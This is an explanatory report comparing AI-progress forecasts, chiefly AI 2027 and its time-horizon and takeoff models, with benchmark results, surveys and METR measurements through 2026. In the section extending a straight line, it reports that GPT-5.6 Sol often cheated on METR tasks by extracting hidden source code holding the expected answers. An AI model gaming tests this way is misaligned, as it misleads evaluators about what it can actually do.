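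Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 came true, but many were easy to make. The scenario describes agents that impress in demonstrations but often fail in practice, research agents that search the internet for half an hour, and coding agents that are beginning to change programmers' work. Its account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already accurate when it was published, as the writers acknowledge.

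Readers of the AI Futures Project questioned some of the generous grades. One noted that on the project's graph, Agent-1 appears to need an 80% time horizon between one working week and one month. No model in early 2026 was close to that, yet many statements about Agent-1 were graded as correct. Another objected that tighter safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic did not justify grading biological weapons risks as on track. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter protection, which is weaker than showing that a model is dangerous.

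### How outsiders graded the scenario

An early outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favourable than the scenario writers' own. It found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, so the scenario was "weeks, not months" ahead of reality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified and about 61% on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of OSWorld, both within four points of the predictions. A few days later, an agent built on GPT-5 reached 70% on OSWorld-Verified.

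Commenters disputed both comparisons. The 82% came from a setup in which the model tries each problem several times and another program picks the best answer. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many attempts this took. The review's author replied that a benchmark measures what a system can do, regardless of cost. On that basis, one commenter calculated that scores had risen by 2 points a month, about 67% of the scenario's pace of 3 points a month. The AI Futures Project, using scores without repeated attempts, put the pace closer to 20%. Much of the disagreement about SWE-bench Verified is over whether to count scores that rely on repeated attempts.

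The dispute about OSWorld matters less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the original version and about 36% on the revised one, while OpenAI's Operator agent fell from 38% to 31%. The scores moved in opposite directions, so they don't show that the revised test is easier or support a consistent correction.

The review also shows how a small delay grows when projected forward. If events due after four months take five, then events due in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would arrive around June. Another commenter replied that the delay was longer than a month, because Sonnet 4.5 came out almost at the end of September and still fell short of both scores. The same commenter also objected, more basically, that a forecast made in April for August is not much of a test, since even a firm sceptic of the scenario would probably have made similar predictions over such a short period. Respondents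 to a separate forecasting survey predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, 7 points above the actual 81%.

A separate tracker follows 53 predictions, many of them descriptive. In 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule and 10 as on track, which together make up 51%. Another 4 were behind schedule, 13 were "emerging" and 9 could not yet be tested. Excluding the untestable predictions raises the success rate to 61%, and excluding the emerging ones as well raises it to 87%. The rate therefore depends mostly on what "emerging" means.

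The tracker also found that predictions about security risks tended to come true earlier than predictions about general capability. Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. In the scenario, comparable hacking ability arrives with Agent-2 in early 2027. The 65% figure for the overall pace of AI progress averages over such differences, so it would have been a poor guide for someone preparing for cyberattacks.

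### Stretching the calendar

Kokotajlo uses the pace multiplier to forecast. His method is to write a detailed scenario, compare it with events for a while, and then adjust its remaining dates to match the pace so far. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32. Full coding automation (the Automated Coder milestone) then arrives in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. The Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027 at 75% and in early 2028 at 60%.

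Projecting the rest of the scenario from its pace so far assumes that whatever slowed the first part will slow the rest by the same factor. But *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores through 2025 and 2026, and feedback from automated research dominates only after that. In the story, AI makes algorithms improve 4 times as fast in March 2027, 10 times as fast in June and 50 times as fast in September. The parameters that set the speed of that climb had little effect on SWE-bench scores in 2025. *AI 2027* itself says that events in 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times faster or slower than in the story.

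The AI Futures Project's own forecasts don't delay every stage of the scenario by the same factor. In February, the group expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. When it accounted for this in the AI Futures Model, the start of takeoff moved to mid-2028 and superintelligence to mid-2030. Kokotajlo expected coding automation later, in 2029, but then a takeoff of about one year instead of two. In August, he moved his Automated Coder forecast forward by only one month to account for the 75% pace, because three other methods already gave similar dates.

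A constant delay would also fit the gradings. At the end of 2025, nine months after publication, a pace of 65% put events almost six months into the scenario, or about three months behind. If events had then moved at the scenario's speed, they would still have been three months behind in mid-August 2026, having covered 13.5 of 16.5 months. That is a pace of 82%, close to the middle of the August range.

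So the grade could have risen without any acceleration relative to the scenario, even if the set of predictions had stayed the same. A late start would produce the same rise, and the revised estimate of AI's usefulness in early 2025 is one reason to suspect a late start. The Automated Coder would arrive around August 2027 if progress is running at a steady 75% of the scenario's pace, or around April 2027 if it is simply three months late.

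## What do time-horizon models predict, and how far do the data test them?

AI 2027 supports its dates with a model that extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI can take over coding. Models of this kind have since put that point anywhere from 2027 to the 2040s. METR's measurements fit a current doubling time of about three to four and a half months. They don't show whether each doubling takes less time than the last, which can change the forecast by years.

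### The model behind AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to predict when the first superhuman coder would arrive. They defined it as an AI that would let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for every research engineer it has, with each agent coding 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Their simpler method starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes in early 2025, and calculates when the horizon will reach the level a superhuman coder needs.

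That level is a matter of judgement. Lifland thought the required horizon would be about six months if it were measured on real projects at an AI company, using the times the best people would take. For horizons measured on METR's own tasks, his estimate rose to ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

Both forecasters used a doubling time of 4.5 months, between the long-run trend of about seven months and the faster one since 2024. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction d of the time before it, the time for n doublings is

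T × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

The table applies this formula to the two required horizons, counting 2,000 working hours to the year.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The forecasters' required horizons differ by a factor of 80. This moves the predicted date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months if the doubling time shrinks. The choice of curve therefore matters more than the required horizon when that horizon is long.

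The full model also adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they release, and accounts for AI speeding up research along the way. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

Lifland gave more weight to a second method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, the set of AI research engineering tasks, then adds time for whatever those tasks leave out. Lifland's central estimates of the added time, at the 2024 pace of progress, were 18 months for longer tasks, 7 for speed and cost, 6 for working without automatic feedback, and about 12 for everything else. Lifland's median was December 2028. Three professional forecasters who used the same method arrived at 2032.

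### What titotal found

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of these models, much of it about the shrinking doubling times. As n grows, d^n approaches zero and the formula approaches T/(1 − d), which is 45 months for the values in AI 2027. The horizon becomes infinite at that point whether it starts at 15 nanoseconds or 15 minutes.

titotal also showed that many curves fit METR's data. Six examples, each with a plausible story behind it, put the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never. The critique found a similar problem in the second method. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used each forecaster's own estimate of when AI would reach the top score. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that the original explanation of this step was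 unclear.

Running the model backwards exposed an error, because the code implied that AI had slowed research in the years before 2025. Lifland had meant the speedup of algorithmic research to rise from 1.1 to 8.5 with the part above 1 growing exponentially, which gives 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead made the whole speedup grow exponentially, which gives 3.06. Algorithms account for half of progress in the model, so overall progress at the halfway point was about 2.0 times as fast as in 2024 instead of 1.4 times. Fixing the error moved the median forecast nine months later.

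The model also ignored diminishing returns, so a one-time boost to research permanently sped up software progress. Lifland corrected this in May 2025, which moved the time-horizon method's forecast 13 months later. Together, the corrections moved its median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the estimated chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

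The AI Futures Project described revisions like this as normal in a young field and maintained that a flawed model is better than intuition alone. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but the corrections roughly doubled the expected wait from the date of publication. The largest corrections concerned how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of the research itself, and were unrelated to METR's data.

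### The case for ever-shorter doublings

In its reply, the AI Futures Project largely defended its view of the curve's shape, and said it should have assigned more than 45% probability to each doubling of the time horizon taking less time than the last. One reason is that time horizons are measured by how long tasks take people. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and to reach infinity with finite effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR's researchers made the same argument when they introduced the measure.

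Another reason is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes a good deal of specialised knowledge, while someone who can already manage a thousand-year project needs to learn little to manage one of two thousand years. Both of these long projects depend on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. These skills help with almost any long task, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many tasks at once.

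The reply also addresses the 15-nanosecond example. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to a later date. This answers the objection about starting points well, but the rate at which doubling times shrink still has no support from data.

Lifland estimated the rate by judging how hard various jumps were before looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave about 0.7. The newer AI Futures Model uses a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fits past data badly. If these judgements are right, doubling times shorten most at horizons of weeks and months, for which METR has almost no tasks. The horizon could also double steadily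 for many years and still eventually become infinite.

In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a 90% probability that doubling times will shrink. An early sign, Lifland said, should be METR's success curves becoming flatter as AI catches up on the longest tasks, but there was no clear evidence of this yet. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that the accelerating phase has already begun for programming tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI that can recognise its mistakes can keep going until it succeeds. On many other tasks, poor judgement still holds AI back. Most of METR's tasks are easy to check, so horizons measured on them could start to accelerate well before AI gets similarly better at the rest of a researcher's job.

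### One record, two grades

The curve that most readers of AI 2027 saw was drawn separately from both methods. It was meant to show each doubling of the horizon taking 15% less time than the last, but a coding mistake applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. Starting from 4 minutes, three doublings of the horizon give 8, 16 and 32 minutes, while three doublings of its logarithm give 16, 256 and 65,536 minutes. The resulting curve rose faster than the model's central path during 2025 but was at a similar level at the start of 2027.

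In spring 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander used this chart to present new results from OpenAI's models as early support for their forecast. titotal objected that a curve the forecasting model had not generated could not show whether that model was right. The AI Futures Project apologised for the error but pointed out that it had made the case look weaker than it was, since the wrong curve was higher in 2025 than the model's own.

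Because the two curves differ, METR's 80% horizon got two grades in February 2026, 1.04 against the model's central path and 0.66 against the chart. The central path comes from simulations that reach the superhuman coder in March 2027, but the 1.04 grade is not strong support for that date, because nine months is too short to distinguish a constant doubling time from a shrinking one. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon would double twice in 9 months if the doubling time stayed constant and in about 8.5 months if it shrank by 10% each time.

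Two paths can also match AI 2027's schedule but give different horizons. The 80% horizon of three working weeks expected by the end of 2026 comes from the original model's central path. According to the AI Futures Project, a path drawn by hand for its newer model to match the same schedule reaches a horizon of about a year, 17 times as long.

### Coding, then taste, then takeoff

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 to replace the models behind AI 2027. It simulates a leading AI company through three stages.

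The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The model projects the company's chips and staff, calculates effective compute, and converts it into a time horizon. The predicted arrival date depends on how long a horizon the Automated Coder needs. As AI improves, the share of coding tasks it can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The curve levels off at 105%, an artificial figure that lets AI reach 100% at a definite point instead of only approaching it. Lifland recalled in the AXRP interview that even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast, because experiments remain a bottleneck.

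The second stage automates research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting them. In the model, five times better taste gives five times as much useful research from the same experiments. The modellers surveyed researchers about the gap between a typical colleague and the best one, and the latest central estimates are about fourfold. They estimated how fast AI would cross that gap from how quickly it had moved through the human range in other skills. AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when it matches the best human researcher.

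The third stage is takeoff, in which AI improves its own software. The speed of takeoff depends mainly on two numbers, M and β. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves research taste enough to multiply research output by 10^M, but the next tenfold gain needs 10^β times as much accumulated research as the one before. If β is 1 and M is 1.2, research output rises 16-fold while the research required rises tenfold, so the next gain takes 63% as long. If M is 0.8 instead, output rises 6.3-fold and the next gain takes 1.6 times as long.

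With Lifland's settings at release, better taste sped up progress in this self-sustaining way in 38% of simulations. Takeoff can still be quick in the other simulations, because the company keeps adding chips and its coding improves. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues accounted for the time needed to train a new model before the company can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

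The new model initially gave later dates than the old one. Lifland attributes much of the difference to the new model's smaller estimate of how much AI helps with research before the Automated Coder arrives. The errors in the old model were in the part that modeled this effect.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and many of their values are educated guesses. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa proposed a much smaller alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons at all. Two equations do most of the work:

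growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C·S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated. The first equation is the usual law of software progress, with separate exponents for labour and compute. As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do, so automating 99% of tasks multiplies the labour on each remaining task by 100. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises after that.

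Kwa deliberately made the model conservative. In it, AI never automates everything, capabilities don't accelerate unless the inputs do, and research taste is not a separate skill. The model can therefore forecast when AI will do nearly all AI research, but it provides little information about the speed of takeoff afterwards. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

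A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. In January 2026, AI had automated between 25% and 50% of research tasks. If that share and v both start in the middle of their ranges, AI automates 99% of them in about 5.7 years, or by autumn 2031. The fastest value of v gives three years and the slowest about eight. If software efficiency grew only threefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated in early 2025, the middle case would move to early 2033. The calculation leaves out the help from automation, which would bring the date forward, and the slower growth in compute that Kwa expected after 2029, which would delay it.

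Kwa's main complaint about the AI Futures Model was its sensitivity to d, the factor by which each doubling shrinks. Changing d alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The range is wide partly because growth in chips and staff slows around the end of the decade in the model, so any doublings still needed by then take much longer. Kwa considered time horizon too poorly defined to determine d, and expected that direct measures of how much AI helps researchers would narrow the range.

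The simpler model's dates still depend heavily on v and on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and Kwa set both by judgement. Kwa also did not think it feasible to test the model on data from before 2026, because AI had automated so little research before 2025. The model's advantage is that users can see which assumptions matter and argue about them directly.

### A shift of a year and a half

The AI Futures Project's spring 2026 update drew on both new data and new judgements. In response to METR's newer results, Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

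The formula for shrinking doublings roughly reproduces the change in Kokotajlo's forecast. This calculation assumes an 80% horizon of one hour at the start of 2026 and a d of 0.92, and ignores everything else in the model. With the old settings, the horizon reaches the required three working years after 45 months, in autumn 2029. With the new ones, it reaches the required one working year after 30 months, in mid-2028, which is 15 months earlier. The shorter doubling time alone would bring the date forward by 12 months, and the lower requirement alone by 3. Most of the shift therefore came from the doubling time, the part of the update that rests on measurements.

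The required horizon would matter much more if the doubling time were constant. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which would take more than six months at four months each. No test of current models can show which requirement is right, because a company will find out what horizon an Automated Coder needs only when it has one.

### What the measurements can separate

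Suppose the 50% horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Reaching a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, would then take 7.4 more doublings. The table compares a constant doubling time of four months with one that starts at four months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling.

| Horizon | Doublings | Constant | Shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
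| 24 hours | 1 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 48 hours | 2 | 8 months | 7.6 months |
| 192 hours | 4 | 16 months | 13.8 months |
| 768 hours | 6 | 24 months | 18.7 months |
| 2,000 hours | 7.4 | 30 months | 22 months |

The path with shrinking doubling times reaches a horizon of one working year around the end of 2027, and the path with a constant doubling time reaches it about eight months later, in mid-2028. After two doublings the paths are still less than two weeks apart, so a single early or late model release could hide the difference. The shrinking path doesn't have twice the horizon of the constant one until about July 2027, when the horizons are roughly 460 and 230 hours.

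On either path, the horizon passes the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks during the first doubling, before the paths separate. The starting point is also uncertain. With a constant doubling time, the horizon would take 35 months from February to reach a working year if its true value that month was 5 hours, but 20 months if it was 66 hours. This 15-month range is nearly twice the gap between the two paths.

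The data provide a better test of the doubling time itself. METR's estimated 50% horizon rose from 1.0 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. A seven-month doubling time would have given 2.4 hours, just below METR's interval of 2.8 to 12 hours for Opus 4.5. A doubling time of 4.5 months would have given 4 hours, which is within the interval. The 1.0-hour starting figure is uncertain too, so this comparison isn't decisive by itself, but METR's fit to all models since 2023 also gives a doubling time well under seven months.

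Even a perfect record up to 16 hours would be weak evidence about how horizons grow after that. The original AI 2027 settings start with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches three hours after about 14 months. A constant doubling time of 3.9 months reaches three hours at about the same time and stays close to the first path until then. But the horizon reaches a working year after 34 months if doubling times shrink, and after 51 months if they stay constant.

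Epoch AI's index (ECI) still measures the newest models, but it can't replace the missing horizon measurements. Converting ECI scores into horizons requires assuming how many ECI points each further doubling of the horizon will take, which is the point in dispute. The AI Futures Project expects the ECI to rise by a constant amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, even if horizons accelerate. The high ECI scores of autumn 2026 and METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled are evidence that capability is improving faster. Faster improvement would bring the Automated Coder closer on either curve, so this evidence doesn't show which curve is right.

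## Did forecasts without a takeoff model do better?

Most simple forecasts did worse than the takeoff models because they assumed progress would return at least partly to its pre-2024 pace. A simple forecast using the faster recent pace would have done about as well as the takeoff models. The models' success up to early 2026 therefore came mostly from the trend they started from, and modeling feedback from automated research contributed little.

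### Extending a straight line

In March 2025, METR estimated that the 50% time horizon was doubling every seven months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour, that trend reaches 8.8 hours at the end of 2026 and 12 hours in March 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, 13 months ahead of the trend.

The table compares the seven-month line with two versions of the settings behind AI 2027. In both versions the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Later doublings take equally long in one version, and in the other they each take 10% less time than the one before. All three columns start from one hour in February 2025 and leave out any speedup from AI research.

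| Date and model | 7 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months, shrinking | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4 h | 4.0 h | 4.3 h | 5.3 h (2.8–12 h) |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3 h | 6.3 h | 7.7 h | 12 h (5–66 h) |
| June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 h | 12 h | 18 h | 11.3 h (5–40 h) |
| December 2026 | 8.8 h | 30 h | 83 h | – |

The seven-month line is at or below the bottom of METR's interval every time, while both faster curves are inside it. The June figure is the least reliable because GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) counted such attempts as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the estimate from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours.

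Errors in the human completion times are unlikely to explain why the seven-month line fell short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

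A better straight-line forecast was possible in March 2025, when METR noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, though it had only six data points. A four-month doubling time gives a horizon of 8 hours in February 2026, about the same as AI 2027's curve, which assumes that doubling times shrink.

It wasn't obvious at the time which trend to extend. Traders in the prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) put 44% on a result below 8 hours, the level that a seven-month doubling time implied, and only about 32% on 12 hours or more. Some earlier expectations had been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. The longest horizon METR had measured by then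 was GPT-5's, at 2 hours 17 minutes.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Most of the 421 respondents came through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior, with 73% reporting some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

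| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

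The FrontierMath median looks better than it should because two opposite errors partly cancelled out. About a third of the respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Their median was about 30% too low, while the median of those who answered later was about 10% too high.

Revenue was the worst miss among the quantities that grew quickly. Respondents could give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the SWE-bench result 87% of the time, but the revenue result only 58% of the time. Part of the miss came from the survey's starting figure, which relied on OpenAI's August 2024 revenue. By December, the three companies were probably earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $22 billion. The outdated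 starting figure therefore accounts for about half of the miss in proportional terms, and faster growth than respondents expected accounts for the rest.

The survey also lets us compare takeoff modellers with other forecasters. Ajeya Cotra came third. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, among 413 scored forecasters, staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 10th, 16th and 41st. All three did well but didn't beat the best forecasters outside the project. Kokotajlo and Larsen lost the most ground on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than there was.

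Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. Beliefs about takeoff made little difference to accuracy over one year, as one would expect from the takeoff models. The 2026 survey closed in January and added questions on how much AI speeds up work, but nobody can score it until the year ends.

### Too high on SWE-bench, too low overall

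Some respondents had good reasons to expect a high score on SWE-bench Verified. Companies trained for it, reasoning models suited it, and scores on other benchmarks had risen quickly once they rose above the bottom of the range. But scores on this test had little room left to rise. The models that Epoch AI ran on it solved 87% of the problems between them, so a single model would have had to solve more than all of them combined to reach the median forecast of 88%.

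Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing benchmarks. The logistic curves behind the ECI use odds, the number of problems solved for each one failed. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast implied that the odds would rise 2.9-fold, but they rose 1.7-fold. On Cybench, it implied a threefold rise, but the odds rose 8.5-fold. Across the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the geometric mean of the implied rises was threefold, and that of the actual rises was fourfold. The respondents therefore underestimated average progress across the four, even though they overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, the best known.

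Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, made a related mistake. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) explains that on such a curve a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds a few points a year will guess too low on a hard new test and may guess too high on an old one near its ceiling.

The results also depend on the choice of questions. Survey questions can cover only tests that exist, and some of the largest gains came in work that few people were forecasting. Revenue has no ceiling and can jump when AI becomes reliable enough for a job that customers previously gave to people. Cotra's own 2025 forecasts had the same pattern as the survey's SWE-bench and revenue results. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath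 and had predicted revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure.

### Who was too slow in 2026?

Forecasters without takeoff models mostly underestimated AI capabilities in 2026. The table includes results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting world events).

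| Forecaster | Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
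| Todd, August 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | Too long for METR's tasks |
| Cotra, January 2026 | ECI, end of 2026 | 169 | 174 in November |

The LEAP forecasts follow the old trend closely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey launched on 20 April. Doubling every seven months from there gives 3.4 hours at the end of the year, which was the experts' median forecast. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

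All three groups also expected progress to slow afterwards. Their median dates for an 80% horizon of eight hours were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Starting from Mythos Preview's result, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 even if it doubled every seven months.

Superforecasters have underestimated AI before. On three benchmarks, language models beat the forecasts made in a 2022 tournament, and superforecasters underestimated progress the most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Skill at forecasting elections and wars may not help much with a quantity that grows several-fold a year, because expecting a return to normal then leads to large errors.

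In Todd's comparison, AI researchers did better than superforecasters overall but still expected progress to be too slow, and progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of that difficulty by the end of 2027. His forecasts from early 2025 often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, because he couldn't tell whether the speedup would last. The forecast most at risk of being too high is his $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026. He correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

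Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress. Todd calls their error small and suggests that anything they forecast for six months ahead should take 6 to 18 months. But an event that takes 18 months instead of six has happened at a third of the predicted speed. Progress has run at roughly 65% to 90% of the speed AI 2027 predicted, so some of the company leaders' forecasts did worse by that measure.

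Cotra's January forecasts were more explicit extrapolations. The ECI stood at 154 and had been rising 15.5 points a year, which gives 169 or 170 after 12 months. Her median of 24 hours for the time horizon was slightly above the old trend. In March she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the 24-hour figure already looked much too low, because Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Her new guess was that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. Reaching 100 hours from 12 in February takes about three doublings in ten months, which is close to the pace METR has measured since 2024, so her guess didn't require any further acceleration.

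In August, she scored ten practical milestones in Planned Obsolescence (2026). She had given five about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and five harder ones about 20%. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It was also finding publishable mathematics, although its write-ups might not yet be good enough for a top journal. No AI had organised a wedding, and she had found no clear case of one organising a child's birthday party. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and video and logistics roughly on schedule. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

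*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) makes a stronger version of that point by comparing forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. AI 2027's horizons were more than 110 times as long as both. METR had already found large differences between kinds of work, so these ratios don't refute the trend in its own tasks. More seriously, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, both the straight-line extrapolations and the takeoff models will have overestimated progress on real research, even where they underestimated benchmark scores.

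### Did the feedback loop help?

AI 2027's model beat the seven-month line mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic chose a shorter doubling time. For February 2026, shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 4.5 raises the predicted horizon from 3.3 hours to 6.3, or almost one doubling. In the scenario, AI makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast by early 2026, which makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast. If this speedup had grown steadily from zero over the preceding year, it would have added a month and a half of progress, or a third of a doubling. The shorter doubling time contributed about three times as much as AI's speedup of research.

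The aggregate benchmark forecasts for 2025 were nearly as good without any explicit feedback loop. There was also little acceleration to predict in that period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic compares the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 until then. Nearly all the forecasts for 2025 therefore cover months before the acceleration METR describes.

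The autumn of 2026 is the first period in which feedback could have given takeoff models a clear advantage. Cotra's straight line for the ECI was five points too low by November, and takeoff models predict that progress will eventually outrun such lines. But the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts in August rated so much AI-driven acceleration by November as very unlikely, so they were more accurate about the direction than the timing. Epoch AI's 14-point yearly trend would put the best public model at about 176 in June 2027. If the ECI instead rises twice as fast from its November level of 174, it will reach about 190, well above what a straight line with the old slope can explain.

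## How much is AI speeding up AI research, and did the models expect it?

METR's November assessment implies that AI was speeding up capability progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Hardly anyone had forecast so much acceleration by then. In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave it less than a 4% chance. The estimate is rough, though. Anything from about 1.2 to 2.4 would fit METR's findings, and a figure near 1.2 would have surprised few forecasters.

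### Trials with programmers

The most direct way to measure a speedup is to randomize when people may use AI. METR did this between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks on their own projects before learning whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers' estimates of how much AI helped them were unreliable.

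In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, or worked 1.22 times as fast, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, or worked 1.04 times as fast, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect.

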